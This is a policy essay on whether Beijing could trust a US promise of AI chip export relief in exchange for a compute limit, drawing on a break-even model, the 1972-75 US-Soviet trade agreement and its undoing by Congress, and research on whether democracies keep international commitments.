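# Can Beijing Trust a US Promise of AI Chip Relief?

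## What chip relief means and when a promise of it can be believed

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, tightening and loosening the rules several times. Under one proposed bargain, the US would ease some of these restrictions, and China would accept binding, checkable limits on the computing power it devotes to AI. China would be making a real concession in exchange for a promise about future US policy, so the bargain's value to Beijing would depend on how long the US kept that promise.

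### Chips, compute and export controls

Developers train an AI model by running huge quantities of text, images or other data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Almost all of this work is simple arithmetic. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, an AI chip does thousands at once, and a large data centre links tens of thousands of AI chips. Running the finished model for users takes more of the same chips. In the field, "compute" means the total computing power available to train and run AI models.

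Anthropic, a leading US AI developer, has called compute the most important ingredient in building the most advanced models, and the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, has published a similar judgement. Both want strict controls on China, so they have reason to stress the point, but Chinese demand supports it. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million units of a single Nvidia chip.

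Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips at the centre of the dispute. The weakest of those that matter here is the H20, which Nvidia built to fit within US export limits for China, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The H200 is from the same generation, Hopper, but is much stronger for training and running advanced models. Blackwell, the next generation, is stronger again. Older chips can still matter in large numbers, and AI Frontiers pointed out that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers run on H200s. The Hudson Institute estimated that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, and thought the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

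Export controls are government rules on which goods and technology may go abroad, to whom and for what use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The rules restrict AI chips according to their performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the thresholds BIS sets under two product classifications, 3A090 and 4A090, and the controls on the machines that make chips. According to AI Frontiers, the Biden administration lowered its performance threshold over time, so the controls covered a growing share of China's imports.

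A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to a Chinese buyer must apply to BIS for a licence, and the outcome depends heavily on which review standard officials apply. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application on its merits. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026), a new rule in January 2026 moved the H200 and weaker chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for eligible buyers in China and Macau, but Blackwell chips were too powerful to qualify.

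BIS also controls exports by customer, using an Entity List of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, was under investigation for supplying US computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, December 2026) describes the episode.

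"Chip relief" here means any easing of these controls for China. BIS can grant a licence, rewrite the rule under which it judges applications, or suspend a rule for a fixed period. Congress can also write relief into a statute. An administration can undo its own licences, rules and suspensions on its own authority, but repealing a statute takes new legislation.

### The proposed bargain

In the simplest form of the bargain, the United States lets China buy more or better AI chips. In return, China accepts a compute limit and lets outsiders check that it complies. A compute limit is a binding cap on the chips or computing power that China or its firms may own or use.

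Published proposals come close to this but don't quite match it. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States could buy large numbers of state-of-the-art chips if they made verifiable commitments to safe and secure chip practices and inspectors found them compliant. Access is the reward there too, but the commitments concern how a state handles its chips more than how many it has. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Goldstein and Salib start from the pace of AI development. They argue that China will never sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

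Checking a compute limit would take a lot of work, but the steps are clear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) divides the job into locating existing chips, tracking new ones as they leave a small number of factories, and monitoring what the chips do, at first with inspectors who have continuous physical access. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) surveys methods that governments could put in place within about a year to confirm where a chip is, who is using it and what for, and suggests that the same methods could help monitor international agreements.

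These mechanisms all check China's side of the deal. Inspectors can count the chips in a data hall in Guizhou, but they cannot verify what US licensing policy will be in three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of verification methods, describes the same difficulty with shared export controls, which appear hard to protect against a country that later decides to break them.

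Neither Washington nor Beijing is close to signing a deal. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development, saying America must stay ahead of China, and the executive who had proposed the slower pace conceded that a verifiable US-China limit might be out of reach (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had dismissed a pause because, he said, the Chinese would not pause. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress 2026) read his remark as leaving a little room if China cooperated. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to coordinate with Beijing on safety but opposes chip relief, a position he restated in November (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). China's commerce ministry had already attacked his plan in September (Stan 2026,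 *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found no explanation from either side of how that would work.

Beijing has rejected a plan that keeps the controls, but that doesn't show what it would give up to have them eased. Chinese negotiators have pressed for relief on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and on chip-design software, according to the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2025). But when Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, he seemed to have received nothing from China in return, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. The relief so far has therefore not tested whether China would accept a compute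 limit in exchange.

### Why timing creates the problem

BIS can withdraw relief in a day, in some cases by writing to a single company with no public rulemaking. The US government used such a letter in 2026 for AI models rather than chips. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere.

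China could renounce a compute limit just as fast, but it would then need years to build the computing power it had forgone. While the limit held, Chinese firms would have left data centres unbuilt, and Chinese chipmakers would have lost orders that pay for new production lines. A large data centre needs a site, a power supply and a building before anyone installs a chip. A chip factory takes longer to build and depends on foreign equipment that the United States and its allies also control.

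The Rhodium Group scenarios give a rough sense of the stakes, although Goujon and Reynolds did not model a compute limit. In one scenario, Washington enforces its controls strictly and cancels the H200 licences, and the United States has 12 times as much compute as China in 2027. By 2030 the ratio is 17 if China's chip production grows slowly and 5 if it grows well. China would face this situation after a broken promise, and that is when its domestic factories would matter most. If a compute limit had held those factories back, the ratio would be pushed towards 17.

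Political scientists call a promise a credible commitment when the other side expects the promiser to keep it because breaking it would be impossible or would harm the promiser. A US promise of chip relief has trouble meeting that standard. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that Beijing already assumes Washington may cut off the supply whenever it likes, and will go on subsidising Chinese chipmakers through any temporary easing.

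### Three different doubts

"Can Beijing trust Washington?" runs together several worries that have different causes and would need different remedies.

The sitting president may promise relief and not deliver it, or deliver it and change his mind. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that the administration tightened the chip rules in November 2026, the week of Trump's trip to China, amid divisions among his officials. Goujon and Reynolds attributed the new rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS issued it. A Chinese negotiator therefore has to ask which part of the administration is making the promise. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes the administration's technology policy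 as erratic, driven by deals, and impossible for American firms to plan around as well.

Another worry is that Congress or the next president will undo what this one grants. The Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026, so the new Congress will have no obligation to support Trump's China policy. Before the election, Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, already saw the old bipartisan consensus giving way to a three-way standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) pointed to mixed signals in January 2026, when the administration reopened H200 sales while interest grew in Congress in restricting China's remote access to the same kind of computing power. Even a sincere president cannot remove this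 doubt, because a licence he issues does not bind his successor.

The remaining doubt is whether companies will use their licences, which permit sales but do not compel them. An unused licence is worth nothing to a Chinese data centre. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported more licensed buyers but negligible deliveries. Sales of licensed Hopper products then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. Three weeks later, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026). *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Bloomberg, 2026) quoted the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, on national security "making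 major changes in our marketplace". Beijing has also contributed to the shortfall in deliveries by being slow to let H200s in.

### The break-even calculation

A small model shows how long relief would have to last for the bargain to pay. Suppose that access to US chips is worth *v* a year to China and that the compute limit costs it *c* a year. Relief lasts *L* years on average. After it ends, the cost of the limit persists for another *k* years, while China rebuilds what it had forgone. China gains only if

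*vL* > *c*(*L* + *k*).

The left side is the total China receives, and the right side is the total it gives up. When *v* is larger than *c*, the condition becomes *L* > *ck*/(*v* − *c*). When *v* is smaller than *c*, China loses in every year of the deal, so no promise, however firm, can make the deal worthwhile.

Nobody has measured the real values, but as an illustration, if *v* = 10, *c* = 6 and *k* = 3, China gains 4 in each year of relief and then loses 6 a year for three years, or 18 in all. Relief must therefore last more than 4.5 years, longer than a presidential term, for the gains to exceed the loss. If relief began in January 2027 and ended when Trump leaves office in January 2029, China would gain 8 and then lose 18.

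The 4.5-year threshold can also be stated as a yearly risk of revocation. If that risk is the same every year, relief lasts on average one divided by the risk, counting the year in which it ends. An average of 4.5 years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 22%, and any higher risk makes the bargain a losing one. At 22%, relief has only a 37% chance of surviving four years and is more likely than not to end within three. The average is as high as 4.5 because relief would last very long in a few cases, which may not reassure a government that can make the bargain only once.

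The result is sensitive to the inputs:

| Assumption | Relief must last more than | Highest tolerable yearly chance of revocation |
|---|---|---|
| *v* = 10, *c* = 6, *k* = 3 | 4.5 years | 22% |
| Recovery takes one year (*k* = 1) | 1.5 years | 67% |
| Recovery takes five years (*k* = 5) | 7.5 years | 13% |
| A tighter limit (*c* = 8) | 12 years | 8% |
| Firms deliver less (*v* = 8) | 9 years | 11% |
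| Firms deliver half (*v* = 5) | No duration is enough | None |

The doubts about the president, his successor and Congress all affect *L*, while the doubt about companies affects *v*. The last two rows show that even a perfectly durable licence does not help if Nvidia ships half of what China expected.

The model leaves out several things. It counts a loss in five years as equal to a loss today. Since China's gains come first and its losses later, discounting the future makes the bargain slightly better for China. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the tolerable chance of revocation rises from 22% to about 27%. Chips that have already arrived also keep working after relief ends, so *v* would decline gradually instead of stopping at once.

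A larger omission is that China could itself cheat or quit. The Council on Foreign Relations has published the view that Beijing is unlikely to make robust commitments on AI safety or to keep them. If China secretly kept building, it would lose less from the limit and recover faster, so it could accept a much shorter period of relief. It could also leave early if it saw revocation coming, and get a head start on rebuilding. Strict inspection would prevent the secret building, so the checks Washington would need before trusting China would also increase what China could lose by trusting Washington.

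The model also leaves out any benefit to China from a cap on US developers. Goldstein and Salib had a mutual deal in mind, and slowing US developers would be worth something to Beijing. If it were worth 2 a year on top of the 10, relief would need to last only three years, and China could accept a yearly revocation chance of up to 33%. But the US government could drop its own cap on the day it withdrew the chips, and American firms would have less ground to recover because they already have more computing power.

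## The US–Soviet trade agreement and the amendments that ended it, 1972–1975

The fear that Congress will undo a president's promise has a close precedent in the US–Soviet trade agreement. In October 1972 the Nixon administration promised the Soviet Union lower tariffs and government credit. Over the next two years, Congress attached conditions to the tariff cuts and capped the credit, and in January 1975 Moscow refused to bring the agreement into force.

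### The terms of October 1972

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed to expand trade when they met in Moscow in May 1972, and their ministers signed the trade agreement on October 18. Under its first article, each country would give the other "most-favoured-nation" (MFN) treatment, which means charging the other's goods the same tariffs as goods from most other trading partners. The United States had charged most communist countries higher rates since the early 1950s. MFN status would cut tariffs on Soviet goods by half or more, according to Time's *The Soft-Sell of the Soviets' Top Salesman*. The Senate Finance Committee's *Background Materials Relating to the United States-Soviet Union Commercial Agreements* (1974) gives the example of Russian vodka, whose US retail price would fall from about $8.50 to $6.50.

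Credit mattered at least as much to Moscow. The Export-Import Bank (Eximbank) is a US government agency that helps foreign buyers pay for American exports. On the day of the signing, Nixon authorised it to lend to the Soviet Union, and by the end of February 1974 it had approved $248.5 million.

In return, Moscow agreed to settle its Lend-Lease debt from the Second World War. The United States had sent it $11.1 billion of military and civilian goods under the programme, and after the war asked for payment only for the civilian goods still in Soviet hands. Talks had collapsed in 1952, with Washington asking for $800 million and Moscow offering $300 million. Moscow now promised to pay at least $722 million by 2001. It would pay $48 million in three instalments by July 1975, but the rest fell due only if Congress granted MFN status. If Congress did not, Moscow would keep more than 90% of the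 money.

The American promise was weaker than it looked. MFN status was the one part of the trade agreement that needed action by Congress, so Nixon could not guarantee it. The agreement would last only three years, and Article 8 let each government act to protect its security interests. The credits were vulnerable too, even though Nixon had granted them on his own authority. In March 1974 Eximbank suspended new loans to the Soviet Union after Congress's auditors argued that the president had to judge each transaction separately. The Attorney General disagreed, and the bank resumed lending.

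### The exit tax and the Jackson–Vanik amendment

In August 1972, two months before signing the trade agreement, the Soviet government began taxing educated citizens who wanted to emigrate to non-socialist countries. According to *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj, 2005), a survey for Congress's research service, the tax reclaimed the cost of a person's free higher education. It rose with the level of education, fell with the years since the person had finished it, and could reach the equivalent of tens of thousands of dollars. In practice, it mainly affected Jews who wanted to leave for Israel or the United States.

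Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik, both Democrats, responded in early October with legislation that would deny trade benefits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Their bill was already before Congress when the administration signed the trade agreement. Moscow soon stopped collecting the exit tax, by late 1972 in Pregelj's account, but Jackson and Vanik reintroduced their text in 1973 as part of a large trade bill, and the House adopted it that December. Although the Soviet concession had removed the immediate grievance, Congress went on to demand freer emigration in general.

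The amendment became section 402 of the Trade Act of 1974 (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 93-618*, 1975). It applied to any "nonmarket economy" that did not already have MFN status. Such a country could not receive MFN status, US government credits or a new commercial agreement if it denied its citizens the right to emigrate, put more than a nominal tax on emigration, or charged people more than a nominal fee because they wished to leave.

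The president could waive these penalties only if he reported to Congress that the waiver would substantially promote free emigration and that he had "received assurances" about the country's future practices. The first waiver authority lasted 18 months. To extend it for another year, the president had to return to Congress, where both houses could approve the extension or either could block it. After that, he could renew it annually unless either house voted against the renewal within 60 days.

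Other sections of the law let the president end a waiver or withdraw MFN status at any time, even if Congress did not act. Every new agreement had to allow suspension or termination on national security grounds, or else leave each side free to protect its security. The president therefore had no authority to promise Moscow relief that was harder to withdraw.

### Three readings of one assurance

Henry Kissinger, Secretary of State under Nixon and then Gerald Ford, spent much of 1974 looking for terms that both Jackson and Moscow could accept. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger told Ford that Jackson wanted a more specific list of what Soviet officials would stop doing. Kissinger and Jackson exchanged letters on October 18, 1974, exactly two years after the trade agreement was signed, and Jackson's office released them as *Letters of Agreement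 on Trade and Emigration Amendment for Signature* (1974).

Kissinger wrote that "we have been assured" that Soviet officials would not fire or demote people for applying to emigrate, would handle applications in order of receipt and without discrimination, and would keep the exit tax suspended. He added his own assumption that emigration would rise from its 1973 level to match the number of applicants. Jackson replied that he would consider 60,000 visas a year "a minimum standard of initial compliance" and understood that the president would do the same. About 35,000 Jews had left the Soviet Union in 1973, so meeting this standard would require an increase of roughly 70%.

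The White House tried to narrow the commitment three days later. Ford's press secretary said that Kissinger's letter contained all the assurances the United States had received, according to an editor's note to Sonnenfeldt (1974), *Message From the Counselor of the Department of State*. The statement excluded Jackson's figure without openly contradicting him.

On October 26, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko gave Kissinger a letter rejecting the figure and complaining that Americans had presented Soviet explanations as "some sort of assurances and even almost obligations". Emigration was an internal matter, he wrote, and the number of people wanting to leave was falling. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*, Kissinger did not mention this letter when he testified to the Senate Finance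 Committee in early December. He did warn the senators that Moscow would repudiate any claim of a specific agreement. The Senate passed the trade bill on December 13, and the Soviet news agency Tass published Gromyko's letter on December 18. The State Department (1974) replied that afternoon that the letter changed nothing, and that no agreement on numbers existed with either the Soviet government or Jackson. Congress gave the bill final approval two days later.

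Kissinger had been relying on ambiguity. He could tell senators that Soviet practice would improve, while Soviet officials could tell themselves that they had only described their own laws. This ambiguity could not last under the waiver procedure, which required the president to report publicly that he had received assurances. A president who had to certify to Congress that China was meeting a compute limit could face the same problem if Beijing would tolerate the limit in private but not a public American judgment on its compliance.

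### The Stevenson amendment

While Kissinger bargained with Jackson, Senator Adlai Stevenson III of Illinois worked on a separate bill to renew Eximbank's charter. His amendment became section 8 of the U.S. Congress' *Export-Import Bank Amendments of 1974* (1975). It capped new loans and guarantees for exports to the Soviet Union at a total of $300 million. No more than $40 million of that could support fossil fuel research or exploration, and none could support fossil fuel production, processing or distribution. The president could propose a higher ceiling in the national interest, but both houses of Congress had to approve it.

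The charter ran to mid-1978, so the cap allowed about $75 million a year. Eximbank had been approving roughly $180 million a year in Soviet loans since October 1972. In February 1974 it had another $221 million of Soviet applications pending, equal to almost three-quarters of the entire cap. Moscow had hoped for far more, up to $8 billion according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. Says Detente Not Over*. The ban on financing energy production also undercut plans to develop Siberian oil and gas with American equipment.

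The administration seems to have noticed the problem with the credit bill late. In *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (1974), Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recorded a breakfast with Kissinger on December 18. Dobrynin complained that the bill left his country worse off than in 1972, when it could borrow without any special limit. Kissinger telephoned his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, to check whether this was true, and shouted at him for not having raised it sooner. He then rang Ford, admitted that the administration had concentrated on Jackson and neglected the separate credit bill, and suggested that Ford threaten a veto.

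Dobrynin was writing for his superiors, and his account flatters him. Kissinger also had a reason to plead ignorance in front of a Soviet ambassador. But the outcome fits the account. Congress kept the cap, and Ford signed the bill on January 4, 1975, a day after the Trade Act. The episode suggests that watching one hostile senator is not enough, because the relief depended on several statutes and the less famous bill did some of the worst damage.

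### Moscow's refusal and the argument over its cause

On January 14, 1975, Kissinger announced that Moscow would not put the trade agreement into force (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975). To do so, the two governments had to exchange formal notices, and the new law required Washington to add that the promised three years depended on its continued legal authority. MFN status might lapse after 18 months. The president would also have to tell Congress that he had received assurances about emigration. Moscow replied that the 1972 agreement had promised an unconditional end to discrimination, that the new terms interfered in its domestic affairs, and that it would publicly repudiate any statement that it had given such assurances. Kissinger accepted that Moscow's refusal probably released it from further Lend-Lease payments.

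The United States failed to deliver the lower tariffs it promised in 1972, and the Soviet Union then refused the altered version. Moscow had given up little while it waited, because its payment schedule protected it and it could tighten emigration again whenever it chose. China would have no such protection under a compute limit unless its obligations also waited for American delivery.

Jackson blamed the agreement's collapse on the cap on Eximbank credits, and Vanik agreed. Jackson told reporters that Moscow had wanted billions of dollars for Siberia and that emigration "doesn't loom that large compared with credits", according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Jackson Disappointment over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development*. Both men were defending their own amendment, and the cap gave them something else to blame. Kissinger, who had opposed Jackson's method from the start,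 blamed the public statements made since October but also called the cap "undoubtedly an important factor".

The dates suggest that both the emigration terms and the credit limits mattered. Gromyko rejected the emigration assurances in October, before Congress had finished the credit bill, so that objection cannot have been an excuse invented after the credit was cut. Yet Moscow did not formally refuse the agreement until both bills had become law, and Dobrynin raised both in December. Kissinger guessed that Soviet leaders weighed what they would gain against the intrusion they would have to accept, and decided it was not worth it. That is the most plausible reading. In the break-even calculation, Jackson–Vanik raised the cost *c* and halved the assured duration *L* from three years to 18 months, while Stevenson cut the value *v*. Moscow might have tolerated one of these changes, but it had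 little reason to accept all of them.

The decline of détente, the easing of tension between the two powers, explains less about the agreement's end in January 1975. Time's *Moscow's Hard Line* links the decline to Soviet and Cuban involvement in Angola and Ethiopia, but the main interventions there came later, and in January Kissinger still saw no change in Soviet political intentions. The decline does explain why the trade restrictions stayed in place. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Ford to Seek Removal of Trade Blocks with the Soviet Union* (1975) reported that Ford wanted Congress to lift them. But the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its documents on the Ford years notes that détente had by then become a domestic political issue, and it was a problem for Ford in his 1976 election campaign. In 1980 Carter assured Jackson, in *Trade With the Soviet Union*, that he had no intention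 of changing section 402 while Soviet troops were in Afghanistan.

Emigration figures do not fully support either side. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to 21,000 in 1974 and 13,000 in 1975. Most of that fall came before the Trade Act became law, so the cancelled agreement cannot have caused all of it. Emigration then rose to about 51,000 in 1979 and fell to fewer than 1,000 in 1984, although section 402 remained in force throughout. Soviet policy seems to have followed overall US–Soviet relations more closely than the trade law.

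### How a condition outlived its purpose

The Soviet Union eventually met the test. The White House (1990) estimated that 360,000 people would emigrate that year, and President George H. W. Bush issued a waiver in December. Congress approved a new MFN agreement in November 1991, a few weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved, and the White House's *Agreement on Trade Relations Between the United States and Russia* (1992) carried it over to Russia. Moscow had waited 19 years for the tariffs that Nixon promised. The Trade Act also limited credit to Russia, and Congress repealed that limit only in April 1992 (Justia, *19 U.S.C. § 2487*, 2021).

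Jackson–Vanik itself lasted much longer. In 2005, Pregelj still listed Russia among the countries that fully met the law's emigration test but remained subject to it. The president had to report on Russian emigration twice a year, long after the exit restrictions had ended. By the law's 35th anniversary, its defenders valued it as a symbol of freedom and democracy, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S.-Russian Relations*. Members of Congress had also found it useful as leverage in other disputes, from poultry exports to human rights.

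Congress finally released Russia from the Jackson–Vanik amendment in December 2012, after Russia had joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) and American exporters risked missing out on the benefits of its membership. The same act imposed sanctions on Russian officials connected with the death in custody of Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who had accused officials of fraud. In April 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Congress suspended Russia's normal trade status.

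### China's annual waiver and its end

China was subject to the same law but fared better at first. It gained MFN status in 1980, and presidents renewed its waiver every year. Emigration was hardly an issue. A 1983 paper in the Reagan Library records serious complaints only about Romania, although the waiver also covered Hungary and China.

A change in procedure then made the waiver more secure. Under the 1974 act, either house could end it by a simple vote. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overturn executive decisions in this way, and in 1990 Congress substituted a joint resolution, which a president can veto. After that, opponents of a renewal needed two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

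That protection mattered almost at once. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the annual renewal of China's MFN status became a debate about human rights, weapons sales and trade. The House voted to end that status in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but the Senate did not. Congress also passed bills that would have attached new conditions to renewal, and President Bush vetoed them. In March 1992 the Senate came within six votes of overriding him. President Clinton tied the 1994 renewal to human rights by executive order, then dropped the link when the deadline arrived.

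China never lost a renewal, and Pregelj confirms that every attempt in Congress to block a waiver extension, for any country, failed. The yearly threat still made Chinese companies hesitate to invest in exporting to the United States, where tariffs might jump the following summer. In *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, Handley and Limão (2017) estimated that removing this risk accounted for over a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. Relief that Washington always renewed was therefore worth much less than relief that needed no renewal. Chinese AI companies deciding whether to build around American chips face a similar choice.

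Congress removed the risk in 2000 by granting China permanent MFN status, now officially called permanent normal trade relations. The House voted 237 to 197 in May and the Senate 83 to 15 in September, and the change took effect in January 2002, after China had joined the WTO. Congress acted when powerful American interests stood to lose from the annual review of China's status. China had agreed to open its markets as part of its WTO entry, but American companies could be sure of the full benefit only if the United States gave up that review, and many of them lobbied hard for the bill.

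The permanent trade status that Congress approved for China in 2000 is the best precedent for lasting relief, but it blocked only one route to higher tariffs. From 2018 the first Trump administration put duties of up to 25% on several hundred billion dollars of Chinese goods without revoking that status, using section 301, another part of the same 1974 Trade Act. A statute guaranteeing chip licences would leave a similar gap if BIS could still put the buyers on the Entity List. Congress can also use statutes to tighten controls, as the chip bills now before it would do.

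## Research on whether democracies keep international promises, 1988–2025

The failure of 1975 fits an old complaint that democracies change leaders and majorities too often for foreign governments to rely on them. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of nineteenth-century America, held a version of this view, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*. Since the late 1980s, many political scientists have argued instead that elections, legislatures and open debate make a democracy's promises harder to break. Most of their evidence comes from military alliances, though, whereas chip relief would be a promise to a rival.

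### How domestic politics can hold a government to its word

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a "two-level game", in which a negotiator bargains both with foreigners and with the legislators, agencies and interest groups at home whose cooperation the deal will need. Putnam used "ratification" for any domestic consent a deal needs, from a Senate vote to trade unions' acceptance of an austerity programme. A government's "win-set" is all the deals that could be ratified at home. Two governments can reach an agreement that both will carry out only if their win-sets overlap.

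Suppose chip relief is measured on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (no controls). Beijing would accept a compute limit in return for anything above 40, and Congress would approve anything up to 60, so deals between 40 and 60 are possible. If Congress hardens its position and will approve at most 45, American negotiators can get a better deal, because they can truthfully tell Beijing that it will get no more. If Congress will approve at most 35, no deal is possible.

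Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a leader could keep his word but prefers not to, from involuntary defection, in which he wants to keep it but cannot because ratification fails. Nixon's failure to deliver promised tariff cuts was involuntary. The two can be hard to tell apart from abroad, since a leader who wants to renege may blame his legislature.

Putnam's main example is encouraging because the United States kept its promise. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and President Carter agreed to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The Germans and Japanese enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on his, so he could have accepted their concessions and done nothing in return. Congress had blocked the change in oil prices, but Carter went ahead on his own authority in 1979. Putnam thought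 reneging would have done Carter too much political and diplomatic damage. It also helped that some of Carter's own officials wanted the policy anyway.

Cowhey (1993), in *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, asked why smaller countries had trusted the United States to support the postwar trade system and the NATO alliance. Part of his answer is that domestic constraints can make leaders keep a commitment even when nothing abroad forces them to. When several institutions share power, all of them must agree before a government can reverse a policy. Open politics also lets foreigners watch for signs of a reversal. Beijing can follow a congressional hearing, but it gets no such warning before BIS sends a company an "is-informed" letter requiring a license for certain exports.

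The idea that has attracted most attention since is the "audience cost", the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down in public. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The audience cost grows as the confrontation continues. At some point one leader would lose more by backing down than by fighting, and the other, seeing this, has reason to give way. Fearon expected democratic leaders to send clearer signals because more people can punish them. His model concerns threats, but the same logic could apply to promises. A president would keep a promise he would otherwise break if the punishment from voters would outweigh what he gained by breaking it.

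Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) shifted attention from voters to legislatures. Most agreements need money, laws or administrative cooperation after leaders sign them. If legislators take part early, they reveal what they will support, and the executive drops terms they would later obstruct. If the executive excludes them, they can refuse to implement the deal. Martin therefore saw legislative involvement as a source of credibility, although it makes agreements slower to reach. She also found little evidence that presidents systematically used executive agreements, which don't need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, to get around hostile senators.

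### What happens when leaders change

The first statistical studies compared pairs of countries. *Democratic states and commitment in international relations* (Gaubatz 1996) found that military alliances between two democracies lasted longer than those between two non-democracies or between a democracy and a non-democracy. Gaubatz attributed this to orderly successions and fairly stable public opinion, which prevent abrupt reversals, and to a respect for legal obligations that carries over from domestic life.

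In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, Leeds (1999) used Cold War records of how states behaved toward each other to study everyday cooperation. She argued that democratic leaders can commit themselves more firmly, while autocrats can more easily adjust to new circumstances and survive a failed policy. Two democracies or two autocracies cooperated more readily than a democracy and an autocracy did. The United States and China are a mixed pair, so the finding gives Beijing little reassurance.

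An alliance can also last for decades because nobody tests it. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch examined what allies did in wartime and found that democracies were less likely than other states to intervene on an ally's behalf. The coalition that makes a promise may have lost power by the time the promise must be kept, and the voters who then bear the burden may never have wanted the commitment.

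Some of the disagreement comes from how each study defines a broken promise. A treaty may oblige a state to stay neutral or to fight only a named enemy, so staying out of a war doesn't always violate it. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) compared the terms of treaties with what allies did in wars between 1816 and 1944, and found that allies honoured their obligations about three-quarters of the time. Using the same approach in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found violations more common among non-democracies, but also among major powers, which are better able to withstand the consequences. These findings point in opposite directions for the United States, which is both a democracy and the strongest major power.

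*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) is the most direct test of the effect of leadership turnover. They studied bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001 and recorded when a new leader came to power with the support of different social groups, as when one party replaces another. They found that such changes made non-democracies more likely to abandon an alliance before its agreed end, but had no comparable effect in democracies. This evidence suggests that a change of party in Washington would not lead the United States to abandon an alliance.

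Leeds and Mattes later extended the research to leadership changes from 1918 to 2018, covering alliances, United Nations votes, economic sanctions and trade. In *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, an interview published by the University of California research institute IGCC, Mattes explained that new supporters push a leader towards change while democratic institutions restrain the leader. This pattern held for alliances, UN votes and sanctions, but in trade, both democracies and non-democracies were more likely to change policy when a leader with different supporters took over.

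That exception matters because trade is the closest of the four to chip relief. The finding isn't settled, since earlier work found that trade between democracies changed little when their leaders changed. Both results may hold if the earlier work combined changes of party with successions inside a party. The result on sanctions isn't reassuring for Beijing either, because a democracy that keeps its policies steady will also keep its restrictions, as Russia found under Jackson–Vanik.

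New leaders can also affect agreements that are signed but not yet ratified. Bohmelt (2019), in *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover*, argued that a new leader with a different support base is less likely to ratify a treaty his predecessor backed. A deal that Trump signed in 2027 would face this risk if it were still awaiting approval when his successor took office in January 2029.

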